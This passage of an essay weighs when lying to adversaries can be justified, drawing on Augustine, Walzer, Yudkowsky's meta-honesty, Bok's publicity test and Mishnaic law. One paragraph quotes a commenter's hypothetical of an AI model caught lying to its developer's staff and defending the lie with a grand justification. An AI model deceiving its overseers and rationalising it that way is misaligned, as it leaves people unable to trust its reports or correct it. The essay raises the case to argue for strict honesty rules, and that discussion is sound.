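The care-home manager might have done better with an absolute rule against lying, because she would not have had to judge whether the danger she saw on the morning of the inspection justified a lie. But the same rule would stop the householder from lying to the men who have come to kill her guest. People have tried to keep the benefits of a strict rule while avoiding results like this, either by calling the rule absolute and breaking it in the worst cases, or by stating its exceptions openly.

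### Augustine's rule without exceptions

Augustine wrote two books against lying, about 25 years apart. He disliked the earlier one, *On Lying* (about 395), so much that he ordered it destroyed, and he let it stand only when he found that nobody had done so. In it he sorts lies into eight kinds, from the worst, false teaching about religion, to the mildest, a lie that hurts nobody and saves someone from sexual assault. The householder's lie belongs to the seventh kind, which hurts nobody and hides a man from people who want him dead. He thinks the last few kinds are the least sinful, but he forbids all eight.

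Augustine's main argument is that a liar destroys her own soul. The Bible tells people to love their neighbours as themselves, and a woman who gives up eternal life so that her neighbour can have a few more years on earth loves him more than herself. Augustine then imagines a man who threatens to hang himself unless a woman sleeps with him. Few people would say that she has to sleep with him to save his life, so Augustine asks why she should corrupt her soul with a lie to save a life.

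This will persuade only someone who already thinks the lie is a grave sin. Augustine's own reading of the Bible also makes the penalty look doubtful. In Exodus, Hebrew midwives lie to Pharaoh to save newborn boys, and God rewards them. In *Against Lying*, Augustine explains that God rewarded their kindness and forgave the lie. But if God forgave the midwives, a lie that saves a life need not damn the liar. Augustine answers that hoping for forgiveness after a sin is different from planning the sin because you see no other way to be merciful. This is close to the distinction between an excuse and a justification.

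His argument about threats doesn't depend on eternal life. Persecutors, he says, are telling their victims, "Do evil that we may not". He argues that a victim who refuses isn't complicit in what they do next, just as people who lock their doors aren't complicit in the burglary when thieves break them down. He adds in *Against Lying* that if we agree to commit small sins to prevent other people's larger ones, an enemy can make us do anything wicked by threatening something worse. This is a serious objection to signing whatever armed men demand. It has less force against the householder's "no", which gives the men nothing they want and doesn't commit her to anything else they ask.

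Augustine also worried about trust. The Catholics who pretended to be Priscillianists hoped to convert the real ones. Suppose one succeeds, and the convert learns that his new friend was lying when they met. If the friend explains that he lied only to catch him, the convert can ask how he can know that the friend isn't lying now. In *On Lying* Augustine argues more generally that it would be foolish to believe people who think they sometimes ought to lie, so either we can't trust good people or they never lie.

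But if we know when a good person would lie, we may be able to believe her the rest of the time. The householder would lie to killers, but that gives her doctor no reason to doubt what she says about her cough. The infiltrators were in a worse position because they had lied to the people they wanted to teach.

Some of Augustine's remarks on self-deception fit the modern experiments well. He grants for the sake of argument that someone may do a lesser evil to avoid a greater one, but observes that people rank evils by their own desires and habits, counting as worst whatever they most dread. In *Against Lying* he predicts that one permitted lie will lead to another by small steps until there is nowhere left to stop. He complains that learned men were already drawing up rules for when to commit perjury.

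Augustine acknowledges that his rule against lying can be painful to follow. He gives the case of a dangerously ill man who asks whether his only son is alive. The son is dead, the news may kill the father, and the father will take silence to mean that his son has died. Augustine forbids the lie even here, though he admits that human feeling often overcomes him in such cases and that people would accuse him of killing the man with the truth.

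He is less frank about the harm his rule can do when he discusses Rahab, who hid the Israelite spies. He suggests that she could have said she knew where they were and would not betray them. If the searchers had killed her for it, he says, she would have died a good death. He adds that she had hidden the spies well, so the searchers might not have found them, and that God could have protected them. Few householders can count on either, and if one does so wrongly, the man in her cellar dies because of a rule he never agreed to.

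The practical argument for an absolute ban doesn't depend on this theology. With the invented figures used earlier, a person who trusts her own judgement tells about 53 needless lies for each one that was needed. A ban does less harm overall only if the average needless lie does more than one fifty-third as much harm as failing in a real emergency. That could easily be true in a care home, where the needless lies hide missing nurses and hardly any real emergency requires a lie. Where failing means a death, most needless lies do far less than one fifty-third as much harm.

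The argument also compares a ban with a loose exception rather than a narrow one. If the manager allowed herself to lie only to people hunting someone they mean to kill, she could hardly mistake an inspector for one of them, and the householder could still lie. A ban does not end rationalisation either. The writers who defended mental reservation kept the ban on lying but excused some deceptions by narrowing what counted as a lie.

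An absolute rule makes it easier for other people to judge someone's conduct. If an employee may never lie, her employer only has to find out whether she lied, not whether her reasons were good enough. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), in which the AI company sets out how its model Claude should behave, relies mostly on judgement rather than fixed rules, with a few things the model should never do. In a LessWrong discussion of the document, *Claude's new constitution*, one commenter worried that if staff caught the model lying, it could produce a complicated justification, for instance that the company was endangering humanity and there was no time to argue. Some staff would believe this, so the company might never agree that anything had gone wrong. That is a good reason for a strict rule wherever a group can't check the liar's motives, though the householder's neighbours have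 less need of one because they can see the guns.

### Calling the rule absolute and breaking it

Many people who say "never lie" would lie to protect the householder's guest if they had to. Yudkowsky suggests in *Meta-Honesty* that they might keep quiet about this because people stop taking a rule seriously once they hear it has exceptions. In John M. Ford's novel *Web of Angels*, a teacher forbids his pupil ever to kill. When the pupil eventually kills someone, the teacher admits that he never expected words to prevent all killing. He had wanted the pupil to hesitate until duty left him no choice. Yudkowsky says societies do something similar when they proclaim "Don't kill" as an absolute law, exempt soldiers, and avoid discussing the two together.

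Yudkowsky cites no experiments, and he only guesses that the mind treats "forbidden" as a kind of "impossible". Some people plausibly do hesitate longer before breaking a rule they have always heard called absolute. But he also observes that most people don't treat "don't lie" as absolute, or even pretend to. If so, keeping quiet about exceptions to that rule does less to preserve this hesitation than keeping quiet about exceptions to the rule against killing.

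When exceptions go unstated, people also decide for themselves what they are. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Yudkowsky quotes, argues that people expect everyone to agree, without discussion, on which acts break a shared rule. This probably worked in small groups whose members had grown up together. Among strangers, one person may think false compliments obviously don't count as lies, another may think the same about false tax forms, and each will shock the other.

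An unspoken exception is a particular problem for a rule against lying, because someone who says "I never lie" while knowing she would lie to killers has said something false about her own honesty. She can avoid this by saying only that lying is wrong and changing the subject when anyone mentions murderers, but then her friends can't find out how far to trust her. A family hiding a fugitive also couldn't agree on a story beforehand if nobody could admit they would need one.

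Walzer offers another way to keep a rule that one sometimes has to break. He holds that leaders who rightly break it are still guilty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the tradition goes back to Machiavelli, but Walzer named it "dirty hands", after a play by Jean-Paul Sartre. In the play, a Communist leader says he has plunged his hands into filth and blood, and asks whether anyone can govern innocently. In *Political action* (1973), Walzer answers that he himself couldn't, and gives the example of a leader who orders the torture of a captured rebel to find out where bombs are hidden.

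Walzer wants such a leader to feel guilty. Tillyris, in *Dirty Hands and Suffering*, quotes him as saying this guilt is evidence that the man is good enough for politics. Walzer also thinks private anguish isn't enough and that the wrongdoer should answer to other people. He admired the revolutionaries in Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, who kill a grand duke and accept execution for it.

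Walzer's view fits some lies that an adversary demands well. Suppose the householder signs the false paper to save her daughter, and the fugitive is hanged because of it. Walzer's view explains why it isn't enough for her to say that she had no choice. She owes the fugitive's family the truth, and perhaps she should accept a penalty for perjury. Expecting to have to admit the lie also gives a person a reason to think harder before telling it.

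Guilt is a much less useful safeguard. The care-home manager may feel dreadful about lying to the inspector and take this as proof that she must have had a good reason. Guilt also doesn't make a liar accountable to anyone if nobody discovers the lie.

### Saying in advance when one would lie

Yudkowsky had long tried never to say anything literally false. But he would lie to the Gestapo about Jews in his attic, so he couldn't honestly promise his friends that he would never lie to anyone. He still wanted to make some promise about honesty that had no exceptions, and he settled on one about how he would describe his own honesty.

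Under the code Yudkowsky called meta-honesty, a person may lie only where an unusually honest person would. He insists that nobody should explain the code without this requirement, because otherwise it sounds like permission to lie as long as one admits it. A person following the code must also be willing to defend every exception in public, including to someone who has never heard of the code.

Someone who declares an exception must, if asked, give a frank and accurate picture of when she would lie. Yudkowsky asks himself whether he would lie to hide that he had robbed a bank during a psychotic breakdown, and finds the question hard. He says he would first try technically true statements or a refusal to confirm or deny, and might eventually conceal the robbery to avoid ruining his work. But he would tell the people whose dealings with him depended on his never having breakdowns, and he would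 give up certain positions of trust. This answer isn't very flattering, which makes it more useful to someone deciding how far to trust him.

Nobody may use such questions to find out what happened. If a bank has just been robbed and a friend asks, "Would you lie about robbing a bank?", a frank answer could amount to a confession or a denial. The person asked may say that the question is too specific, or answer a more general one. She should sometimes do this even when she has nothing to hide, so that her reluctance gives nothing away. Yudkowsky suggests announcing that one will pick a random number, or pretend to, and be evasive if it is zero.

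If she says that she "irrevocably" worries about where the questions are leading, the conversation is over. By saying this, she warns the questioner not to rely on any further answers, and she may lie to him if he keeps pressing. Without such a warning, she must not lie about when she would lie, even to an enemy.

Yudkowsky gives his reason in a scene he wrote between Harry Potter and his headmaster, Dumbledore. Dumbledore asks whether Harry would lie about his own honesty to someone he had come to see as an enemy. Harry says no, because if he would, Dumbledore could never rely on what Harry said about his honesty, since Harry might secretly see him as an enemy. Augustine's convert had the same problem with the friend who had lied to catch him.

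### The Gestapo officer who has read the essay

To test the code, Yudkowsky imagines an armed Gestapo officer who knows all about meta-honesty. The officer asks whether Yudkowsky is the sort of person who would lie about hiding Jews in his attic. If the officer had asked whether there were Jews in the attic, Yudkowsky would simply have said no. But here "yes" would make him look disloyal, and "no" would break the code. So he replies that if he were hiding the Führer from Jewish assassins, he would lie to the assassins. He adds that what the officer is really asking about is no more true of him than of the officer.

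The officer says he understands and tells his men to search the attic. Yudkowsky asks what would have happened if he had sworn never to lie about such a thing. The officer says he would have sent twice as many men and arrested Yudkowsky, because a loyal citizen who knew the code would have avoided the question. He also asks why Yudkowsky didn't end the conversation, as the code recommends. Yudkowsky answers truthfully that he was afraid of being shot and thought he could bend that rule. Yudkowsky thinks people should never even need to evade a question about whether a conversation is following the code.

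None of this makes the people in the attic safer. The evasive answer avoids making things worse only because this officer expects loyal citizens to be evasive too. An ordinary officer hears "Certainly not!" from loyal citizens, so he would find Yudkowsky's reply very suspicious. Yudkowsky accepts that his rule would fail someone if the officer would shoot him for evading the question but would believe a lie. He thinks this will never happen, because it requires a Gestapo officer who has read his essay.

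But the men at the householder's door can ask, "Would you tell us if he were here?" without having read anything. It is a natural question after she has said no, and it is about when she would lie. If she isn't allowed to answer "Of course I would", her first lie was probably useless.

One commenter on the essay would lie to the Gestapo at this level as well, perhaps by claiming to have taken a vow of absolute truthfulness and confessing to some minor crime. Another replied that an officer who knew the code would recognise the lie, but agreed that the approach made sense with a real Gestapo officer. Pace's version, which has the same narrow exception everywhere, would let the householder answer the men. Her friends would lose very little, since they would have reason to doubt her only if they feared that she took them for killers.

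Yudkowsky's version could allow the same answer if the absolute promise covered only people who openly ask under the code, though the essay is unclear on this. On that reading, the promise would still reassure the friends it is meant for, but it would not cover the men at the door.

### How the code has worked in practice

In his 2019 review, Pace says he first took *Meta-Honesty* to mean that people could lie as long as they were open about it. Even after writing the review, he misremembered the absolute rule in *Meta-Honesty* as only a very strict one. Yudkowsky had worried that the idea might be too subtle for most people, and these mistakes by a thoughtful admirer are fairly good evidence that he was right.

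Pace worried that people would learn the word "meta-honesty" without learning its rules. If somebody at a gathering said, "I'm not honest, but I'm meta-honest", he expected the others to conclude that honesty was optional there. Two people who understand the word differently may also accuse each other of breaking a promise that neither made. He recommended letting anyone refuse the term and spell out what they mean instead. A later commenter on LessWrong described meta-honesty as mainly being honest about one's rules, without much connection to being very honest otherwise. Yudkowsky had warned against this reading in capital letters.

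Zack Davis's *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful* (2019) objects that the essay deals with a rare problem and neglects a common one. Davis could hardly remember his last outright lie, yet people constantly choose true statements that make them look good. In Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, a government institute that wants to discredit a new metal alloy states that cracks may appear after heavy use and that nobody can entirely rule out some unknown reaction. Davis imagines a young scientist drafting this statement under pressure from his boss, checking after each sentence that it is literally true. He suspects that a rule against lying can train people to mislead others skilfully while congratulating themselves on their honesty.

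Yudkowsky's code helps somewhat here, because under it people should be open about when they would mislead as well as when they would lie. A colleague could ask the scientist whether he would write something misleading to please his employer. But someone has to think to ask, and most readers of the statement will never meet the scientist.

Davis also points out that a rule against lying constrains people most when they are dealing with enemies. Someone who wants to damage an enemy and may not lie can use only damaging truths. An exception for adversaries removes that limit where people most want to be free of it. This is a good reason not to word the exception as "I may lie to bad people", which would let the householder invent crimes and blame them on the men at her door, when she needs permission only to conceal where her guest is.

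GradientDissenter, a LessWrong writer, followed the code for more than four years and described the results in *Reflections on 4 years of meta-honesty* (2025), adding that they would lie about all this in some cases. They said they had become more honest and had mostly stopped inventing excuses for being late or pretending to have heard of things. But hardly anyone asked when they would lie, except out of curiosity. The one serious enquiry they remembered came after they had said that some acquaintances knew nothing about other people's bad behaviour.

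On about four occasions, someone clearly believed them because of the policy. They valued all the benefits they knew of at less than $1,000 in total. They had hoped the code would help them cooperate with people who were wary of them, but it was never very useful outside their social circle near San Francisco.

The code was also hard to follow, because a person can't say truthfully when she would lie without predicting what she will do in situations she has never faced. GradientDissenter often gave noncommittal answers to be safe, which made them less informative. GradientDissenter also sometimes worried about having forgotten a promise not to lie about something, and asked friends whether they remembered one. GradientDissenter wouldn't go out of their way to recommend the code to most people, and thought that writing down each day's lies might do more good.

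This is one person's account of what they call a humdrum life, so it can't show how the code would work under threat. It does suggest that declaring exceptions changes the speaker's habits more than it changes other people's trust.

Declared exceptions can still be bad. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls honesty a hard constraint for himself and lists his rare exceptions, which include games like Diplomacy, playing a character, jokes he reveals within a few minutes, and some dealings with bureaucracy. Most of these deceive nobody for long, but the exception for bureaucracy could be large. A commenter on GradientDissenter's post also sometimes lies to bureaucracies, because they often leave people powerless, but isn't sure this is right. Such exceptions could cover lying to the care-home inspector, who also works for a bureaucracy. But both writers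 have at least published their exceptions, so other people can object to them.

Another commenter thought the main benefit of listing exceptions in advance was to avoid lying to oneself. Someone who has already accepted that she would lie in a given situation is under less pressure to decide afterwards that what she said was true. The householder who decided long ago that she would lie to men hunting a guest can say "he isn't here" and know that it is a lie. The care-home manager probably wouldn't have included inspectors if she had written her own list when she wasn't under pressure.

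## Tests that separate a real case from a rationalisation

Even if the care-home manager writes her list of exceptions in advance, she will eventually meet a situation it doesn't cover. She then has to decide whether she is facing a real emergency or has found an excuse, and she will badly want it to be an emergency. The best-known advice on this decision comes from Sissela Bok's *Lying* (1978), which has separate chapters on lies in a crisis and lies to enemies.

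### How a lie looks from each side

Bok thinks liars judge their own lies much too kindly. In her 2006 lecture *The Burden of Deceit in Public Life*, she says most people value truthfulness more in others than in themselves. They suspect the motives of anyone who has lied to them, but assume they have a good reason when they are thinking of lying themselves.

One of Bok's examples is a recruiter who was proud of inventing bad rumours about job candidates to see how their referees would react. Fullinwider, in *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life*, suggests that she would have felt differently if another recruiter had told her boss an invented rumour about her while he was deciding whether to promote her. But people who have been lied to aren't ideal judges either, because they hardly ever admit that the lie was justified, and the men at the householder's door certainly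 wouldn't admit it.

Speakers and listeners disagree about which kinds of deception are worse. *Meta-Honesty* quotes the summary of seven experiments with 3,883 people, in which speakers thought more about their own guilt and listeners thought more about whether the deception helped or hurt them. When the deception was meant kindly, speakers often thought it more ethical to leave something out than to say something false, and listeners often thought the opposite. So someone who is proud of never stating a falsehood may be protecting her own conscience more than her listeners.

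### Bok's publicity test

Bok proposes three steps for anyone who thinks a lie is needed for a good purpose. The person should look for an honest way to achieve the same thing, set out the moral arguments for and against the lie, and ask how a public of reasonable people would respond to those arguments. Fullinwider explains that the person should, if possible, ask real people, starting with friends and colleagues but going on to "persons of all allegiances", since friends probably share the person's blind spots.

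Bok's test is whether people would approve of a lie, which is stricter than Kant's publicity criterion. Korsgaard's argument could not rule out lying to the disguised philanthropist to get his money. A reasonable public would probably object to this lie, because the money was meant for someone else.

Bok says in her lecture that she sees "no problem in defending openly" a policy of lying to persecutors who are searching for their victims. She also accepts deception in war, as she does violence, most clearly in national self-defence. In *Bok*, Lee quotes her calling deceit and violence "the two forms of deliberate assault on human beings". On this view, having an enemy doesn't by itself justify deceiving him, any more than it justifies hitting him. Bok complains that governments have used self-defence and national security to excuse a vast number of lies they could never defend openly.

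A crisis can also make officials hide things from the people they are supposed to protect. When influenza struck the United States in 1918, the country was at war, and speaking out against the government was a crime. Newspapers kept their coverage cheerful and repeated official assurances that people who took reasonable precautions had nothing to fear. Bok doesn't think President Wilson lied outright about the epidemic, but she thinks critics free to challenge the government might have saved thousands of lives.

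### When nobody can be asked

The householder can't ask her neighbours whether she should lie about the man in her cellar, because any of them might inform on her. Fullinwider admits that people usually can't consult others before they lie. They may be able to defend the lie afterwards. If not, they have to imagine whether reasonable people in other roles would endorse it if they knew.

Both substitutes are much weaker. A liar who is never caught may never have to defend herself, and the care-home manager will probably imagine a public sympathetic to care homes. It is better to discuss the policy before anyone needs it. In peacetime, the householder could have discussed with her friends whether to lie to a murderer at the door, without revealing anything about her cellar.

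The manager could also ring someone who runs another care home before the inspector arrives. This would put nobody in danger. If she doesn't want to ring because she knows the other manager would object to the lie, she is rationalising.

A lot depends on who counts as reasonable. Villagers who were terrified of witches would have approved of lying to a witch, and would have thought themselves reasonable. Asking people "of all allegiances" helps only if they include the supposed witch's friends. More specific questions for the person who wants to lie are therefore useful.

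### Evidence that others could check

One test is to ask the manager what a stranger would see. A stranger at the householder's door would see armed men and hear them say whom they want to kill, but at the care home he would see a man with a clipboard. The manager thinks the inspector is determined to close the home, but her evidence is one curt email and her own fear.

The evidence has to be something others could check, even if nobody is around to check it at the time. It also has to show that the adversary is doing something wrong. An embezzler can easily prove that the auditors are powerful and have ended other people's careers, but neither fact shows wrongdoing. Rumours can mislead an honest person too, because twenty friends who all heard the same story from one man may seem like twenty independent witnesses.

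### Wrongful purpose and the tax collectors

The Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law edited in the early third century, allows people to deceive murderers, robbers and tax collectors with false vows. In *Mishnayos Nedarim Perek 3 Mishnah 4*, a translation with commentary, a man may vow that his produce is *teruma*, the portion reserved for priests, or that it belongs to the king. According to *Mishnah Nedarim 3:4*, Rome let Jews set aside produce for the priests, so the vow might exempt a farmer's produce from customs. Murderers and robbers may have left *teruma* alone because few people were allowed to eat it and it sold cheaply.

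Taken literally, the Mishnah would let people lie to any tax collector. The rabbis of the Talmud objected that this contradicts the principle that "the law of the kingdom is the law". Sefaria's *דינא דמלכותא דינא*, a collection of sources named after that principle, includes their two answers. One is that the Mishnah means a collector with no fixed amount to collect, and the other is that it means a man who has appointed himself.

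Hadran's *Taxman* (2022) explains why a collector might have no fixed amount to collect. Rome sold the right to collect a region's taxes to the highest bidder, who kept whatever he could squeeze out of people above the sum he had promised. Maimonides later ruled that when a king's collector takes a fixed share and adds nothing to it, it is wrong not to pay, whether the king is Jewish or not.

So a collector's power to ruin a farmer doesn't entitle the farmer to lie to him. The test is whether any law limits what the collector takes. The farmer's neighbours can find that out, which makes it a much better test than whether the farmer thinks the collector is wicked. It also counts against the manager, because her inspector has a legal appointment and published standards.

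The rabbis' restriction works less well when the law itself is murderous. An officer sent to deport Jews may have a proper appointment and a precise list of names. To judge his case, we have to ask what the law is for, as Varden does when she denies that Nazi officers represented a public authority.

The Mishnah also allows false vows to protect property, not only to save lives. The historian Zeev Safrai even thinks the words usually translated as "murderers" and "robbers" were names for other kinds of tax collector. The rule therefore helps decide whom one may deceive, but it doesn't show that saving a little money justifies a serious lie.

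### Honest options that are plainly useless

Someone who believes she has to lie should list her honest options and say what would happen if she took each one. The householder's options lead to a search of the cellar, while the manager's lead to an order to fix the rota, which would be unpleasant but would solve the problem.

A person can also make her honest options fail. If the manager emails the inspector late on Friday to ask for more time and he hasn't replied by Monday morning, she may tell herself that she tried. Or she may put off thinking about the visit until he arrives and she can think of nothing but a lie. A useful test is therefore to ask how she ran out of alternatives. The householder ran out because armed men came without warning.

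### Who ends up deceived

A lie to an adversary can easily mislead other people more than it misleads him. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory. President Eisenhower authorised a spokesman to say that the plane had been on a weather mission. The Soviets had captured the pilot, so the story didn't fool them, but it misled Americans until the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, published the pilot's photograph.

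Eisenhower thought of resigning, and Khrushchev stormed out of a Paris summit that Eisenhower had worked hard to arrange. Bok reports that Eisenhower later called the lie his greatest regret as president. *Leviathan's Lies*, in The American Conservative, quotes the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who thought American lying during the Vietnam War was "hardly ever aimed at the enemy".

Liars often say that they can't tell their friends the truth because the enemy would hear of it. The Dutch housewife who told her whole street that a Jewish child was hers had good reason to say so. Her neighbours lost very little by believing her, because they had no decision to make about the child. American voters, however, have to decide about war and peace, and a false story about a spy plane makes them worse at deciding.

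### What the speaker gains

Le and Chopik (2025) note in passing, in *Harnessing the benefits of honesty*, that people are more inclined to be honest when honesty benefits them. A liar who stands to gain should therefore trust her judgement less, but the gain doesn't prove that her lie is wrong. If the fugitive answers the door himself and says that nobody else is home, he saves his life, and his lie is as justified as the householder's. People should be suspicious when the liar gains something beyond escaping the wrong, such as money or a promotion.

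The manager can ask herself whether she would still lie if she were starting a job somewhere else next week. If she wouldn't, she is probably protecting her job rather than the residents. But some gains are harder to notice than a salary. She may enjoy being the person who saved the home, or want to beat an inspector she dislikes. Joseph Nye, writing for Project Syndicate, warns that political leaders easily convince themselves that they are lying for their followers' good when it is for their own convenience.

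### A lie no wider than the danger

A lie can go further than the danger requires by covering too many subjects, reaching too many people or lasting too long. Shiffrin would allow the householder falsehoods only about information the murderer would misuse. The schools of Shammai and Hillel, two groups of early rabbis, argued about a similar limit on false vows to robbers and tax collectors.

The school of Shammai didn't allow oaths, which it considered more serious than vows. It said a man should vow only if the robber disbelieved him, and only what the robber demanded. Suppose a robber tells a man to vow that his wife may receive no benefit from him if he is lying. The man is lying, and he adds his children to the vow. Under Shammai's rule, his wife may still benefit from him but his children may not. The school of Hillel allowed oaths, volunteered vows and additions, so under its rule his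 wife and children may all still benefit.

Anyone can check Shammai's limit by comparing what the robber demanded with what the man said, but it seems harsh to make the children suffer because their frightened father wanted to sound convincing. Hillel's rule is kinder but gives a practised liar more room. The Talmud gives liars even more room by letting a farmer vow that all the world's produce is forbidden to him if his crop isn't the king's, and silently add "today". The rabbis normally disregarded unspoken conditions, but they made an exception for people under compulsion.

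Later scholars also disagreed about how much tax a person could avoid if the collector took more than the law allowed. According to Dafyomi.co.il, some medieval commentators thought that everything he collected was theft, while others thought that people could deceive him only about the excess. The narrower rule is safer, since under the broader one a farmer overcharged by one coin could stop paying altogether.

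The easiest way to justify an extensive lie is to exaggerate the danger. The manager can hardly justify falsifying a year of records if she thinks only about the next inspection, but she can justify almost anything if she thinks she is defending the whole idea of decent care for the old.

### Correcting the record afterwards

The householder needs her lie only while the men are hunting the fugitive. Once he is safe, she should be willing to tell her neighbours what she did, and she will probably be glad to. Someone who expects to own up has to think about what she will say. Telling the truth afterwards also limits the harm to people who believed the lie but had threatened nobody.

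It may be years before someone who lied under threat can safely correct the record. A family sheltering a child under occupation can't know when that will be, but it can decide to tell the truth once the occupiers leave. A manager who has lied to an inspector is more likely to promise herself that she will tell him "when things settle down", which could mean never. She would be more convincing if she wrote him a letter and gave it to someone else to post in three months. Owning up after being caught, as Eisenhower did, doesn't show that a person was ready to correct the record.

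### The same lie from an opponent

A person who thinks her lie is justified should be able to accept the same lie when the other side tells it. Suppose a mob comes to lynch one of the armed men after the war, and his sister hides him. If the householder thinks she may lie to killers, she has to accept that the sister may lie to the mob, even if the householder's friends are in it. The householder may want the man to stand trial, but that doesn't give the mob a right to the truth.

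The manager should imagine that her own mother lives in another care home. If the manager there lied that a nurse was on duty every night, because he was afraid that families would complain and the home would close, she would be furious with him.

A rationaliser can avoid this conclusion by describing the situation so that only his side fits it. Both sides think they are defending the truth, so a rule such as "people defending the truth may lie" sounds impartial while letting each side excuse only itself. The description has to use facts the other side would recognise, such as armed men searching for someone they mean to kill.

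### Applying the tests to four cases

Besides the hidden fugitive, people might call three other cases emergencies. In Pace's example, a traveller says whatever a "pathological institution" requires so that he can board a plane. An employee hides a failure from a powerful boss. A campaigner misleads the public because the industry she opposes is powerful. The table shows how the usual form of each case does on the tests.

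| Test | Hidden fugitive | Boarding a plane | Hidden failure | Misled public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others could check the threat | Yes | Yes, but it is small | Often | Often |
| The other party intends a serious wrong | Yes | Usually not | Usually not | Sometimes |
| Honest options are plainly useless | Yes | Perhaps | No | No |
| Only the adversary is deceived | Yes | Depends on the words | No | No |
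| The speaker gains little else | Yes | No | No | No |
| The lie is no wider than the danger | Yes | Usually | No | No |
| The speaker would correct it later | Yes | Perhaps | Rarely | Rarely |
| She would accept it from an opponent | Yes | Depends on the words | No | No |

The householder passes all the tests as long as she lies only to the men at the door. If she has to lie to her neighbours too, she fails the test about who is deceived and needs the same defence as the Dutch housewife.

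Pace doesn't say what the institution wants him to declare. If it's that he has read forty pages of conditions, ticking the box without reading them hardly matters, because nobody believes or relies on such declarations, though a very strict person might read the pages or stay at home. If it's that he hasn't had a fever this week, the staff and the other passengers rely on his answer. The rule may be badly designed, but by lying he would deceive people who have done him no wrong, and he would gain a trip.

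The case is very different if he is escaping persecution. Suppose officials let people of his religion board only if they promise to come back, and he will go to prison if he stays. He is then a fugitive answering for himself. His reason for flying matters much more than how annoying the institution is.

Suppose a laboratory technician has let a freezer of patients' blood samples thaw. His boss, who shouts at people and has sacked two of them this year, asks whether the samples are all right, and he says yes. He has good evidence that she is dangerous to his career, but she has a proper reason for asking. He could tell her the truth or, if he is too frightened of her, tell the doctors waiting for the results. His lie may give patients the wrong diagnosis, and he wouldn't forgive an airline mechanic who told the same lie about an engine.

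Fear of a boss is still a real problem. Martin (2017), in *The Deceptive Activist*, describes a meeting where the boss asks for problems with a new policy and nobody dares to mention an obvious one. He counts their silence as deception, and it is even lying under one definition he discusses. The example is at least a warning to bosses that frightened people won't tell them what they need to know.

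The technician would have a much better case if his boss asked him who had reported her to the safety regulator, and he knew that she meant to punish that person. If everyone else had said "I don't know", refusing to answer would point to somebody he knew. A false "I don't know" would deceive only her and protect someone else. But if he could safely take the matter to the regulator first, he should do that.

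The campaigner wants to close a factory whose fumes cause about 30 deaths a year, and she tells the newspapers the figure is 300. The owners are rich and have lied about the fumes for years, so she may well be right that they are doing something seriously wrong. But they aren't forcing her to answer a question, and she can publish the true figure, which is bad enough. She is deceiving the people she wants to protect, and some of them may sell their houses or refuse jobs because of her number.

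She also can't object to the owners' methods if she copies them. The owners could say they have to play down the danger to get a fair hearing, because campaigners always exaggerate. Bok points out in her lecture that lies lead to imitation and retaliation, and that a liar damages trust in her whole profession. If the owners expose the false number, people may not believe the next campaigner, even if she has counted correctly. Rationale reports that Bok considered lies for the public good "the most dangerous body of deceit of all".

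Martin's fictional campaigners find a better way to deal with a powerful opponent. They plan to block an arms factory and don't tell the police until they are in position. To provoke the others, one of them asks why they don't invite the police to the planning meeting. The campaigners are withholding the time of a protest, but they haven't told the public anything false.

### Where the tests conflict

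The adversary exception applies only if the other party intends a serious wrong and honesty wouldn't work. Strong evidence against the factory's owners doesn't justify the campaigner's lie if honesty would work. Failing one of the other tests is a reason to look harder for a mistake.

The tests can conflict even in a good case. A woman whose partner threatens her only when they are alone may have no evidence that others could check, yet she does nothing wrong if she lies to him about where she is going so that she can reach a refuge. Demanding witnesses would protect violent people who are careful to avoid being seen. The requirement for checkable evidence should therefore be strictest when someone wants to deceive a court or the public, and much looser when they want to get away from the person threatening them.

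The Colombian soldiers who freed the FARC's hostages did well on most of the tests, and their government revealed the trick as soon as it was over. But they used the Red Cross emblem, and the army would have been outraged if guerrillas had worn it to get into a barracks. Imagining the same lie from an opponent shows what was wrong with using the emblem, but it isn't an objection to the rest of the plan.

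Failing the tests also doesn't make someone blameworthy. Bok describes Margaret Armstrong, who was seven when her father was tried in England for poisoning her mother. He was hanged in 1922. For most of her life she told people that her mother had died of food poisoning and that her father had fallen and broken his neck. Nobody threatened her with anything worse than gossip, so she had no adversary in the sense used here. Bok thinks her deception was surely excusable, because it began when she was a young child and hid something the public had no right to know.

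### Mistakes the tests can't catch

Suppose the fugitive lied when he told the householder that a gang was after him because he had seen them commit a murder. He committed the murder himself, and the armed men are plain-clothes police who shout threats because they are frightened of him. She sees guns, hears threats, and has no time to find out more. As far as she can honestly tell, her case passes every test, but her lie helps a murderer escape. Her mistake is a good excuse for lying to the police, even though they needed the truth.

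A false belief about the threat can make a person pass all eight tests, so passing them may be only weak evidence that the case is real. Villagers who sincerely fear a witch will believe that reasoning with her is useless. They will think that a lie protecting their children is narrow and unselfish, and they would accept the same lie from anyone else whose children were in danger.

Other people's opinions have the same weakness. With the invented figures used earlier, agreement from two other people would raise the chance that an emergency is real from about 2% to about 87%, but only if everyone's mistakes were independent. If the manager tells two friends that a vindictive inspector is about to throw sick people onto the street, and they agree with her knowing nothing else about him, they are mostly repeating her opinion. She would learn more by showing them the inspector's letters.
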